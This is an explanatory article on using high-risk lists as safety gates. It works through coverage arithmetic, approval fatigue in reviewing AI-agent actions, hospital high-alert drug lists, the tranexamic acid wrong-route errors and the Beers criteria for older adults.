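# High-risk lists as safety gates, and the harm that falls outside them

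## How a high-risk list works and how to measure what it misses

A high-risk list is a written list of items or actions that someone has judged dangerous enough to need an extra check. A hospital may require a second nurse's signature for certain drugs, an airport bans certain objects from cabin bags, and a programmer may forbid an AI system to run certain commands without asking first. Because some things are more dangerous than others, the few on the list get strict treatment and the rest get a lighter check or none.

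A high-risk list can fail by naming the wrong things, but even a list that names the right things can miss most of the harm, because far more things are off the list than on it. Telling these two failures apart requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

### List, gate and default rule

A high-risk list specifies which actions must pass a gate before they go ahead, and the gate is what can stop them. A gate may require a second signature, show an approval prompt on a screen, or refuse the action outright. A default rule determines whether an action that no list mentions is allowed, referred to someone for a decision, or refused.

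A denylist names what is forbidden, and anything else may proceed or go on to another check. The airport's list is a denylist, so a traveller can keep a device that nobody thought to ban. An allowlist, such as a doorman's guest list at a wedding, names what may proceed without review, and anything else stops or goes to a reviewer.

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the same contrast for software. Antivirus programs block known bad activity and permit everything else, while whitelisting programs permit only known good activity, as on a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. NIST's glossary gives the same definition under the newer name, *application allowlisting*. The manual calls a list of items not yet classified a graylist, and one way to handle those items is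 to ask the user.

The choice of default matters most when the list is wrong. If an administrator leaves a harmless program off an allowlist, somebody will complain the same day, but a dangerous program left off a denylist goes unnoticed until it does damage, and perhaps longer if no one traces the damage back to it.

Many real systems mix the two forms. For AI agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes applying deny rules first, then allow rules, and sending whatever is left to a human. An older example comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. The Labor Department kept two lists of jobs for deciding whether an employer could bring in a foreign worker. Jobs on the first, where workers were scarce, got automatic approval, and jobs on the second, where workers were plentiful, got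 none. Both lists gave clear answers, but the rule for unlisted jobs relied on general data about the local labour market, and some courts rejected it. The department replaced that rule in 1977 with a test of the employer's own efforts to recruit, then revised the rules again in 1980.

### Why people use lists

The legal scholar Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) offers three criteria that help in assessing the advantages of a list. A rule should be transparent (everyone reads it the same way), accessible (people can apply it without much effort) and congruent (it produces the results its author wanted). Diver compares three rules an official might write for when airline pilots must stop flying. The first bars anyone over sixty. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses long tables that combine age, experience,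 blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The age limit is very transparent and accessible, but it does badly on congruence because it grounds fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they take a lot of work to apply.

A high-risk list resembles the age limit. A new employee can learn it in an afternoon and apply it in seconds, and an auditor can check afterwards whether people followed it. ACUS makes a similar case for precise rules in general, arguing that they let people know where they stand, keep decisions consistent across many officials, make disputes less expensive and make review easier. But such rules also catch cases they should not, or miss cases they should catch. Aviation regulators accepted the first of these errors in the age-sixty rule, apparently because retiring some healthy pilots early did little harm compared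 with an air crash.

The main reason not to check everything is that reviewers' attention runs out. Hospital software that warns doctors about drug allergies is a well-documented case. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates that can exceed 90%, and describes how clinicians get into the habit of dismissing false alarms and so overlook true ones too. People who work with AI agents call this approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone must approve many mostly harmless requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when time was short. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a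 US government consultation, and Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it checked only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. How fast real reviewers tire is an open question. The allergy alerts suggest the assumption is plausible, and if it holds even roughly, each check on a harmless action makes the reviewer less likely to catch a dangerous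 one later.

### Danger per use and share of the harm

So there is a good case for concentrating on the most dangerous items. Those items may not account for most of the harm, however, because harm also depends on how often each item is used. A chainsaw is more dangerous than a kitchen knife each time someone picks it up, but most households use knives daily and chainsaws rarely or never. A family that locks up the chainsaw but not the knives has made a sensible decision about the chainsaw, and may have prevented very few cuts.

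Coverage is the share of all harm, in a stated population and period, that comes from listed items. For the family, it is the share of the year's cuts that came from the tools in the locked cupboard. The remainder is unlisted harm, which comes from actions that the list did not send to the gate. If n is the number of uses, h the average harm per use, L stands for listed and U for unlisted, then:

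coverage = (n_L × h_L) / (n_L × h_L + n_U × h_U)

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an organisation carries out 10,000 actions in a year, 500 of them on its high-risk list.

| Invented example | Actions | Share causing harm | Harmful events | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 500 | 4% | 20 | 26% |
| Unlisted | 9,500 | 0.6% | 57 | 74% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.77% | 77 | 100% |

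A listed action is almost seven times as dangerous as an unlisted one, so whoever wrote the list chose well, but the list covers only 26% of the harm. A gate that stops half of the listed harm would prevent ten of the 77 harmful events, or 13%, and a perfect gate would prevent only 26%. There are nineteen unlisted actions for every listed one, so a listed action would have to be nineteen times as dangerous as an unlisted one for the list to cover half of the harm.

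The gate is still worth the effort. It takes 500 checks to prevent ten events, or 50 checks per event. If the same check worked equally well on unlisted actions, preventing one event there would take about 333 checks. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* makes the equivalent point about medical treatment, where doctors need to treat fewer people for each success if they treat only those at high risk. Checking listed actions can be the best use of the next hour of checking even if it leaves three quarters of the problem in place.

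Epidemiologists have worked with this tension for decades. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* restates Geoffrey Rose's version, that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than the few at high risk. A standard measure in the field, the population attributable fraction, is similar to coverage. *Population attributable fraction* explains that it estimates how much disease would disappear if a risk factor did, so it counts only the extra harm. If the 500 listed actions became as safe as the others, they would still cause three of their 20 harmful events, so the fraction is 17 out of 77, or 22%, a little below coverage.

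In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024) applied existing risk scores to about 30,000 people in Norfolk, England, whose health records ran for 29 years. Across the scores, the tenth of people ranked highest at the start accounted for at most 16% of later dementia cases, and the top fifth for at most 32%. Roughly seven in ten cases came from people at normal risk. A much lower threshold catches more cases but makes the list much less selective. With such a threshold, one score caught 86% of the cases but labelled more than two thirds of the group as high-risk.

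These lists contain people rather than actions, and dementia is hard to predict. Even in the best-performing group, only 235 in every 1,000 people developed it, compared with 125 in every 1,000 across the whole cohort. A more accurate predictor would give higher coverage. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that when many cases arise in the high-risk group, targeting that group can be the more efficient strategy. Whether it is depends on how the harm is distributed, which the list doesn't show.

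### When some harms are worse than others

So far every harmful event has counted the same. That is often wrong, and correcting it can reverse the conclusion. The h in the formula is an average harm per use, which means the chance of an event multiplied by how bad the event is. (Diver's imaginary official measures the risk from ageing pilots in the same way, as the risk of accidents times their consequences.)

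As an example of the weights people choose, Turan's study assigns 1 point for interrupting a human about a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the system should have blocked. If we apply the two larger weights to the invented example, with 50 points for each listed event and 5 for each unlisted one, listed harm totals 1,000 points and unlisted harm 285. With the same list and gate as before, coverage rises from 26% to 78%, and the gate, which stops half of the listed harm, now removes 39% of the total.

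This is the best reply to someone who dismisses a list because of a low event count, but it is easy to abuse because someone has to pick the weights. Turan acknowledges that the fifty-to-one ratio is a chosen value and that one of the study's main results depends on it: the policy with the lowest weighted loss was to send almost everything to a human.

A single rare catastrophe can also distort severity-weighted coverage. Suppose one of the seventy-seven events is a disaster that weighs 50 points and the rest weigh 1 point each. Coverage is 55% if the disaster came from a listed action and 16% if it came from an unlisted one. In a case like this, one year's weighted coverage depends more on luck than on the list. It seems safer to report the plain count beside the weighted figure and to state the weights.

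### Finding what got through

All of this assumes that someone knows how much unlisted harm there is. In practice, that number is hard to get because the gate records only what reaches it.

Two error rates describe how well a gate sorts actions. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. For a spam filter, these are the share of spam that reaches the inbox and the share of genuine mail that ends up in the junk folder.

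The first of these shares depends heavily on which harmful actions are counted. In the invented example, the gate stopped ten of the twenty harmful actions that reached it, a false-negative rate of 50%. Across the whole organisation, the system missed sixty-seven of seventy-seven harmful actions, or 87%. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the safety of the whole arrangement. Even a gate that refused every listed action would leave a false-negative rate of 74% across the organisation, and it would block 480 harmless actions, about 5% of all the harmless ones.

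Doctors call the underlying mistake verification bias. If they give the definitive test only to patients whose first scan looked suspicious, they never find the cases that the scan missed, and, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, the scan appears to miss fewer cases than it does. The remedy in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* is to give the definitive test to a random sample of people whose first result was clear, and to make the sample big enough to contain some missed cases. In the paper's example data set, 97 of the 6,745 people with a clear first result (fewer than 2%) had received the definitive test. However, the remedy puts people with no sign of disease through procedures they probably do not need.

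American lawyers do something similar with documents. When two sides in a lawsuit agree on keywords for finding relevant files, they can randomly sample the files the keywords did not match and count how many are relevant. The law firm Hunton describes a case in which the court found this "elusion test" reasonable and proportional.

A low rate of harm among unlisted actions can still mean more harm in total than occurs on the list. In the invented example, 0.6% of the 9,500 unlisted actions turn out harmful, which is 57 actions, compared with 20 harmful events on the list. A small sample may miss this harm entirely. An auditor who examines 100 unlisted actions at random will find no harmful ones more than half the time. With a sample of 500, the auditor would find three on average, and none about one time in twenty. But the list also contains 500 actions, so an audit of that size would take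 about as many reviews as the gate itself.

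## Hospital lists of high-alert drugs

Hospitals have kept lists of high-risk drugs for decades. A widely used one comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit that works to prevent medication errors. ISMP calls the drugs on its list high-alert medications, meaning that they are more likely than other drugs to cause significant harm when someone uses them in error. Such errors may be no more common than errors with other drugs.

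### How ISMP makes the list, and what hospitals do with it

ISMP's first list, published in 1989, contained six drugs, all of which are still listed today. According to NABP, an association of pharmacy regulators, 100 pharmacists, nurses, pharmacy technicians and others helped with the latest revision by judging whether each drug in the 2018 edition still belonged and suggesting additions. AHRQ PSNet's *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), an entry in a US government library on patient safety, adds that ISMP also drew on error reports and expert review. The main addition in 2024 was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding.

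The 2024 edition is still current, and ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) continues to cite it. ISMP has since revised a separate set of recommended practices for 2026–2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*.

ISMP defines high-alert drugs by the harm each error can do. A drug that does slight damage in each of many errors does not qualify, however large the total harm. Britain's National Health Service has a different list because it defines high-risk medicines as those most likely to cause significant harm "even when used as intended". *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* (Alanazi, Tully and Lewis, 2019) reports that the British list has eight classes, including antipsychotics and antibiotics (because of allergies).

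Some health systems add a clause for new drugs. Health PEI (2026), the health authority of Prince Edward Island in Canada, tells staff to treat any new drug in a listed class as high-alert until someone updates the list. This covers a new blood thinner, for example, but not a drug of a kind that nobody has thought to list.

A high-alert list protects patients only if the hospital attaches safeguards to the drugs on it. ISMP suggests standardising how staff order, store, prepare and give these drugs, restricting access to them, adding warning labels and automated alerts, and adding redundancies such as a check by a second person. Neuromuscular blockers, which paralyse the muscles, including those used for breathing, get especially strict safeguards. ISMP's *Three New Best Practices in the 2024-2025 Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices* advises hospitals to keep them out of units that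 don't routinely need them. Elsewhere, they should be kept in special kits or in locked compartments of a dispensing cabinet, and the cabinet should prompt staff for the reason they need the drug, or for whether the patient is on a ventilator, before releasing it.

Hospitals differ in which drugs they require staff to double-check. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 94 of 97 hospitals required a double check before staff gave chemotherapy by injection or infusion, and 73 required one for chemotherapy by mouth. Asked which other drugs needed a double check, only 16 of 64 hospitals named insulin and seven named heparin, a blood thinner. The question was open-ended, so some respondents probably forgot to mention their hospital's rules, but apparently only some hospitals require a second nurse to check insulin.

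### Coverage in a children's hospital

Finnish data make it possible to work out the list's coverage in one hospital. *Medication errors related to high-alert medications in a paediatric university hospital* (Kuitunen, Saksa and colleagues, 2023) examined the medication error reports that staff in the children's department of Helsinki University Hospital filed from 2018 to 2020. The 234-bed department treated the most difficult cases from all over the country. Reporting was voluntary and anonymous, and it included near misses caught before they reached a child. Reviewers in each unit, usually a senior doctor and an assistant head nurse, coded the reports, including how much harm the patient had suffered.

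Of the 2,132 reports the researchers kept, 743 (35%) involved a drug on ISMP's 2018 list. The list had grown so much since 1989 that these reports involved 71 different drugs on it. Intravenous nutrition came up most often, followed by concentrated salt solution and concentrated potassium chloride.

The study's counts give the following coverage at each level of severity:

| Recorded outcome | Reports with listed drugs | Reports with other drugs only | Share from listed drugs |
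|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 347 | 707 | 33% |
| Minor harm | 135 | 208 | 39% |
| Moderate harm | 27 | 24 | 53% |
| Severe harm | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Unknown or missing | 230 | 449 | 34% |
| All reports | 743 | 1,389 | 35% |

Harm was recorded in 166 of the 743 reports on listed drugs (22%) and in 233 of the 1,389 reports on other drugs (17%). An error with a listed drug was therefore about a third more likely to end in recorded harm, as ISMP's definition would lead us to expect. But the other drugs appeared in nearly twice as many reports, so listed drugs accounted for less than half of all harmful reports (166 of 399, or 42%). Their share was 55% for moderate or severe harm (31 of 56) and 80% for severe harm alone (4 of 5).

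Listed drugs made up 35% of the reports, so a list that picked out the same number of reports at random would have covered about 35% of the harm, not far below the actual 42%. Most of the list's advantage is among the severe cases, but there were only five of these. Four involved listed drugs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true share of about 28% to 99%. The estimate is steadier for the 28 reports that involved severe harm or received one of the two highest risk ratings, of which 16, or 57%, involved listed drugs. In one of the 16, a pump was set to deliver dopamine, a heart drug, at 23 millilitres an hour instead of 0.23. Six involved morphine, and one involved intravenous nutrition, the listed item that staff reported most often.

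About a third of the reports (679) have no known outcome. Coverage would be 63% if every unknown outcome were harmful for listed drugs and harmless for the others, and 20% if the reverse were true. Both extremes are unlikely because outcomes were missing about equally often in both groups, but they show how far the missing data could move the 42% figure.

Voluntary reporting may also distort the figures in either direction. Staff may feel more obliged to report an error with a drug they know to be dangerous, which would make coverage look higher than it is. Doctors, who tend to report the severe errors, filed few reports here. Nurses were presumably already taking extra care with listed drugs, so the remaining harm probably understates the harm those drugs would cause without that care. Kuitunen and colleagues also left out some listed drugs that the department did not regularly use, such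 as oxytocin.

The findings differ for older patients. In *What Severe Medication Errors Reported to Health Care Supervisory Authority Tell About*, Linden-Lahti, Takala and colleagues (2021) studied 58 medication cases that Finland's national regulator investigated between 2013 and 2017. Thirty of them ended in death or severe harm. Only 36% of the 131 drugs involved in the 58 cases were on ISMP's lists. Of the twelve drugs that came up more than once in the fatal and severe cases, seven were not on ISMP's lists, including furosemide (a diuretic), quetiapine (an antipsychotic) and metoprolol (a heart and blood pressure drug). The British list would have covered quetiapine because it includes antipsychotics as a class.

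These figures count drugs rather than harm, and nearly half of the cases involved several drugs, so 36% is not strictly the share of harm that the list covers. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the worst errors nearly always involve listed drugs. The patients were 74 years old on average and took most of the drugs by mouth, whereas most of the listed drugs in Helsinki were given to children intravenously. Linden-Lahti and colleagues suggest that severity may depend on the drug and also on the patient's age and other illnesses, which a list of drug names leaves out.

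### Tranexamic acid, 1980–2025

Tranexamic acid stayed off ISMP's list for decades after doctors first described the harm it does when injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. The drug keeps blood clots from dissolving, and doctors give it into a vein to limit bleeding in surgery and after childbirth. For many of the same operations, an anaesthetist numbs the lower body by injecting a local anaesthetic such as bupivacaine into the spinal fluid. The two drugs come in similar vials or ampoules, sometimes with the same blue cap, and hospitals often store them close together.

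Tranexamic acid injected into the spine by mistake blocks the chemical signals that restrain nerve cells, usually causing violent seizures. In *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* (2026), Yousfi, Nobile and colleagues put the reported death rate at 36% to 50%. Their patient, a 32-year-old man having varicose vein surgery, survived but had lasting problems with memory and concentration.

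The main events were these:

- 1980: Researchers described the drug's toxicity in the spinal fluid, as Moran, Bishop and colleagues (2022) recount in *Tranexamic acid at cesarean delivery*.
- 1988: Doctors published the case of a patient who received 75 mg in the spine during an appendix operation. According to *Accidental Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid*, the patient had seizures and recovered fully.
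- 2015: ISMP described a 68-year-old woman who received the drug in her spine before a knee replacement and spent 23 days in hospital. The same year, a review of spinal drug errors in childbirth included four deaths from tranexamic acid, as Patient Safety Solutions' *Spinal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* (2019) notes.
- April 2019: Patel, Robertson and McConachie published a review of 21 cases reported since 1988. Ten patients had died, and 16 of the reports dated from 2009 to 2018. Patient Safety Learning's *Catastrophic drug errors involving tranexamic acid administered during spinal anaesthesia* (2019) gives a mix-up of ampoules as the cause in 20 incidents.
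- May 2019: ISMP's *Dangerous Wrong-Route Errors with Tranexamic Acid* warned hospitals after two new reports in a single month.
- September 2020: A coalition of US safety bodies issued the National Alert Network's *Dangerous wrong-route errors with tranexamic acid* (2020). ISMP's *NAN Alert! Dangerous Wrong-Route Errors with Tranexamic Acid* describes the three cases behind it, all in knee or hip surgery and all with seizures.
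- December 2020: The US Food and Drug Administration sent out its own alert, FDA (2020), and announced changes to the drug's labels.
- March 2022: The World Health Organization issued an alert. Moran and colleagues knew of three mix-ups in South Africa in the previous December and January, two of them fatal.
- 2023: A second review covered 22 cases from July 2018 to September 2022. According to Lefebvre, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling a Recurrent Wrong Drug-Wrong Route Error*, 36% of the patients died.
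- January 2024: ISMP's new list included tranexamic acid injection.
- February 2025: FDA announced that it was still receiving reports of the same mix-up, including deaths.
- Late 2025: FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and advised hospitals to add the drug to their own high-alert lists. In Europe, EMA's *New safety information for healthcare professionals* (2025) described mix-ups from across the EU.

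The drug reached the list 36 years after the 1988 case and nearly five years after ISMP's warning of May 2019. Part of the delay is probably because ISMP uses error reports and surveys to build the list. These can include a danger only after someone has recognised it, and this one is easy to misread. In one of the South African cases, the doctors attributed the convulsions to eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and only an outside review identified the drug as the cause. Moran and colleagues add that staff may be reluctant to report errors that end so badly.

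The danger from tranexamic acid also grew without any change in the drug itself. After trials found that it reduced bleeding, hospitals used more of it, and anaesthetists began to keep it on the trolley beside the spinal anaesthetics. A list that was right when experts drew it up can be wrong ten years later because a drug is now kept somewhere else. Tranexamic acid is fairly safe when injected into a vein, as intended. The harm comes from the combination of drug, route and look-alike vial, and a list of drug names covers only the drug.

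In ISMP's defence, it repeatedly warned hospitals about tranexamic acid before 2024, though not through the list. The two reviews contain at most 43 cases in total, over more than three decades and many countries. Even if many cases went unreported, leaving the drug off probably made little difference to how many harmful errors the list covered. The unlisted drugs in Helsinki, with 233 reports of harm in one department in three years, look like the larger gap. But ISMP designed its list for drugs that do terrible damage in a single error, and few drugs fit that description better than tranexamic acid.

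Nobody knows whether listing tranexamic acid has helped. FDA was still receiving reports of mix-ups in 2025, but there might have been more without the listing. There is reason to expect only a modest effect, because a check on tranexamic acid starts only when someone knows they are holding it. An anaesthetist who mistakes the vial for bupivacaine has no reason to follow the special procedure.

For this reason, the strongest recommendations are to keep the two drugs physically apart. *Preventing Wrong Drug-Wrong Route Errors Involving Tranexamic Acid and Local Anesthetics* (2025), a joint statement by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation and ISMP, recommends that hospitals remove tranexamic acid vials from operating areas and stock only premixed infusion bags, which nobody is likely to confuse with a small vial of anaesthetic. American hospitals took a similar step in the 1990s. After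 concentrated potassium chloride had killed patients, they began to remove the vials from wards and allow only the diluted form.

Special connectors that fit only spinal equipment are another option, but ISMP points out that if someone draws tranexamic acid into a spinal syringe by mistake, the syringe will still fit.

Premixed bags help only if people use them. Lefebvre and colleagues describe a 67-year-old man who had a knee replacement at a hospital that required staff to order tranexamic acid from the pharmacy in bags. The surgical team seldom followed this policy. An anaesthesia professional took a vial of tranexamic acid and a vial of the drug intended for his spine from the cabinet, then filled a syringe from the wrong one. The patient received 250 mg of tranexamic acid in his spine and took about 13 months to recover. In the United States at the time, vials made up 81.5% of the tranexamic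 acid supply and bags 16.9%.

### Whether double checks work

For many listed drugs, the gate is a second nurse who checks the drug and the dose before the patient gets it. There is little strong evidence for this practice, though it is well established.

*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. That is 29% fewer errors, or one error avoided for roughly every 1,160 double checks. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

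A hospital in the Australian state of Victoria let one nurse check drugs that had previously needed two, including insulin, chemotherapy and high-dose potassium chloride. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports four administration errors in the seven months after the change, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to rule out a large change in either direction. They also come from incident reports, and fewer mistakes may be noticed when a nurse works alone.

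A systematic review found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, the review also found that most of the comparative studies either did not define an independent double check or did not look at whether nurses carried one out. A finding of little or no benefit could therefore mean that double-checking does not work or that nurses rarely did it.

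In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says it contains five units of insulin, and the second agrees. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that both kinds occur, so a completed form does not prove that the check was independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons why nurses skip or shorten the procedure. Nurses also sometimes do so because they see little risk in the drug or little need for the check. The two nurses may also rely on each other and both pay less attention.

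We can combine these figures with the Helsinki data for a rough estimate. If a second check prevented 29% of the harm from listed drugs, and those drugs accounted for 42% of harmful reports, the total would fall by about 12%. This is generous because it assumes that nobody in Helsinki was already double-checking these drugs. However, a well-run independent check could do better than those in the old comparison, so the estimate may also be too low.

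ISMP ranks checklists and double checks fourth among seven kinds of safeguard and advises hospitals to use them selectively. Its top-ranked safeguards are measures that make an error physically difficult or impossible, such as taking the vials away, and its lowest-ranked are training and written policies. The joint statement on tranexamic acid describes education and double checks as "insufficient on their own". Kuitunen and colleagues cite a 2016 ISMP article titled *Your high-alert medication list is relatively useless without associated risk-reduction strategies*.

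### Rule-breaking with drugs that seem safe

A list of dangerous drugs might also lead staff to assume that drugs not on it are safe and to take less care with them. The study by Alanazi and colleagues provides some evidence about this, but less than it first appears to.

The researchers went back to 59 interviews with junior doctors in the UK, which they had recorded for three earlier studies of prescribing errors. In the 47 usable interviews, the doctors described 108 errors. The researchers used the ISMP list and the British one to sort these into 39 errors with high-risk medicines and 69 with other drugs. They then classified the causes, separating mistakes and slips from violations, in which a doctor knowingly breaks a rule.

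The doctors described six violations, all with drugs that were not high-risk. One doctor was unsure how often a patient should take nystatin, a treatment for thrush, and wrote three times a day without looking it up, reasoning that it was "a safe error". Another sometimes left the duration off an antibiotic prescription because the pharmacy would ring back to ask. Most of these doctors were in a hurry, and several relied on a pharmacist or senior colleague to catch the problem.

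The ordinary drugs were also the only ones for which doctors described being reluctant to ask for help. One doctor guessed a dose of ibuprofen because looking up such a familiar drug would have seemed stupid, and the guess was wrong.

Errors with high-risk medicines had other causes. Some doctors struggled with complicated dose calculations. Others made errors that were possible only because of the extra safety rules, such as forgetting to write the quantity of a controlled drug in words as well as figures, as British law requires.

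Six violations are very few, and if they were distributed at random among the 108 errors, all six would involve ordinary drugs about 6% of the time. The doctors were also volunteers recalling their own mistakes, and a doctor may find it easier to admit a violation with nystatin than with morphine. Fifty-nine interviews can show how some doctors think and suggest what larger studies should look for, but they can't establish how common the behaviour is.

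They also cannot show whether a list causes it. The interviewers never asked about high-risk medicines, and the researchers applied the lists only afterwards. The doctors may have been following their own sense of which drugs are dangerous, which they would have had without any list. To separate the effect of a list from the doctors' own judgment, researchers would need to compare how staff handle the same drug before and after a hospital adds it to the list or takes it off.

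## Drugs to avoid in older adults, and the drugs that put them in hospital

Hospital staff use ISMP's list to decide which drugs to handle with extra care. Two other American lists, the Beers criteria and a measure in the HEDIS set of quality indicators, cover drugs that people aged 65 and over should generally avoid. National data show that the drugs on these two lists cause only a small part of the recognised drug harm that puts older Americans in hospital.

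### Who writes the two lists

Mark Beers, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues drew up the first Beers criteria in 1991 to identify drugs whose potential harm to nursing home residents outweighed the expected benefit. An update in 1997 extended the criteria to all older adults, and the American Geriatrics Society (AGS) later took them over. *Medications-Beers Criteria* (Firebaugh, 2026) dates the last full update to 2023, and PharMerica's *Marking 35 Years of the Beers Criteria* mentions another planned for 2026.

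*American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria® for potentially inappropriate medication* (2023) describes how 12 experts from medicine, nursing and pharmacy updated the criteria. The panel first voted anonymously on each entry in the 2019 edition and discussed any that three or more members doubted. They then searched five years of research, found 33,965 references, and summarised 451 papers in evidence tables. A second anonymous vote and a period of public comment followed.

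Unlike ISMP, the panel excluded individual case reports from its evidence. It weighed how often and how badly each drug harms older people against its benefits. The list includes diphenhydramine, an older antihistamine that can cause confusion, as well as diazepam and related sedatives, which make falls, fractures and car crashes more likely.

The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit that assesses American health insurers, produces a set of quality measures called the Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set (HEDIS). One of them tracks the use of "high-risk" drugs in older people. Such measures usually adopt the part of the Beers criteria that lists drugs to avoid whatever the dose or illness, probably because an insurer can check those from prescription records alone. NCQA and the government agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older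 Americans, both have representatives on the Beers panel.

Neither list blocks prescriptions by itself. HEDIS counts prescriptions after doctors have written them, and the Beers panel calls its criteria "a blunt instrument" and asks people not to use them punitively. But regulators and the companies that manage drug benefits also use the criteria, which gives doctors a reason to avoid listed drugs even when nobody blocks the prescription. Since 2025, Medicare has required hospitals to report whether they have ways of avoiding inappropriate drugs for older patients. The American Geriatrics Society's *AGS News* (2026) promotes a care programme as one way to comply, and that programme includes a review against the Beers criteria.

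### Which drugs led to emergency admissions

*Emergency Hospitalizations for Adverse Drug Events in Older Americans* (Budnitz, Lovegrove and colleagues, 2011) identified which drugs put older people in hospital. The study used records from 58 hospitals chosen to represent the United States. Trained coders read the notes of every emergency visit, picked out the visits in which the treating doctor blamed a drug, and recorded up to two drugs per case. The researchers excluded self-harm, drug abuse, withdrawal and cases where a drug had failed to work.

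For 2007 to 2009, this gave 5,077 admissions of people aged 65 and over. Budnitz and colleagues used these to estimate that there were 99,628 such admissions a year nationally (95% confidence interval 55,531 to 143,724). Nearly half of the patients were 80 or older.

The table shows the main drugs and the two lists. The rates are admissions per 10,000 outpatient visits at which a doctor ordered or continued the drug. The last column shows the approximate number of visits, calculated by dividing the admissions by the rate.

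| Drugs | Admissions a year | Share of all admissions | Admissions per 10,000 visits | Visits a year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 33,171 | 33.3% | 20.0 | 17 |
| Insulins | 13,854 | 13.9% | 19.1 | 7 |
| Oral antiplatelet drugs | 13,263 | 13.3% | under 5.0 | over 26 |
| Oral diabetes drugs | 10,656 | 10.7% | under 5.0 | over 21 |
| Digoxin | 3,465 | 3.5% | 5.0 | 7 |
| All Beers drugs | 6,607 | 6.6% | 1.1 | 60 |
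| Beers drugs except digoxin | 3,170 | 3.2% | 0.6 | 53 |
| HEDIS high-risk drugs | 1,207 | 1.2% | 0.4 | 30 |

Warfarin, a blood thinner, played a part in a third of the admissions. Warfarin, insulins, oral diabetes drugs and oral antiplatelet drugs (such as aspirin and clopidogrel, which also prevent clots), alone or in combination, played a part in 67%.

In most of these patients, the drug's intended effect was too strong. Warfarin caused an estimated 21,010 admissions a year for bleeding, and nearly all the admissions from insulin and other hormone-related drugs were for low blood sugar, often with seizures, confusion or loss of consciousness. Budnitz and colleagues classed about two thirds of all the admissions as unintentional overdoses, which include cases where a drug had too strong an effect as well as cases where the patient took too much of it.

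HEDIS drugs accounted for 1.2% of admissions and Beers drugs for 6.6%. The researchers counted listed drugs at any dose and for any length of time, even where the criteria allowed them, which tends to raise the Beers figure. This matters most for digoxin, a heart drug that the criteria allowed in low doses or for certain irregular heart rhythms, because it accounted for over half of the Beers admissions. Without digoxin, the Beers share falls to 3.2%, and in more than half of those cases an unlisted drug was also implicated. The researchers also left out drugs that the criteria restrict only for patients with particular illnesses, which tends to lower the figure.

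Budnitz told Drug Topics' *Four drug classes cause most ADE admissions in elderly* that the small role of the listed drugs was more surprising than the large role of warfarin and insulin. An earlier study by the same team had found a similar pattern. It used data from 2004 and 2005 and counted all emergency visits for drug harm, including those of patients who went home the same day. At the time, the Beers criteria contained 48 drugs or classes of drugs, according to NEJM Clinician. The drugs listed as ones to avoid in all circumstances accounted for 3.6% of older people's visits, while three other drugs (warfarin, insulin and digoxin) accounted for 33.3%. Warfarin alone accounted for 17.3% of older people's visits, according to *Risk of Hospitalization Associated with Cardiovascular Medications in the Elderly Italian Population*.

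### Why the lists covered so little

Doctors ordered or continued Beers drugs at about 60 million visits a year, more than three times as many as for warfarin, but warfarin led to about 18 times as many admissions per visit. The explanation from the invented example, that the listed items are more dangerous per use but much less common, therefore doesn't apply here.

Oral diabetes drugs and antiplatelet drugs had lower admission rates than digoxin, but together they played a part in nearly a quarter of the admissions, partly because so many people took them. Visits are only a rough measure of use, since patients on some drugs see a doctor more often than others. The visit numbers also rule out the possibility that Beers drugs caused few admissions because doctors had stopped prescribing them.

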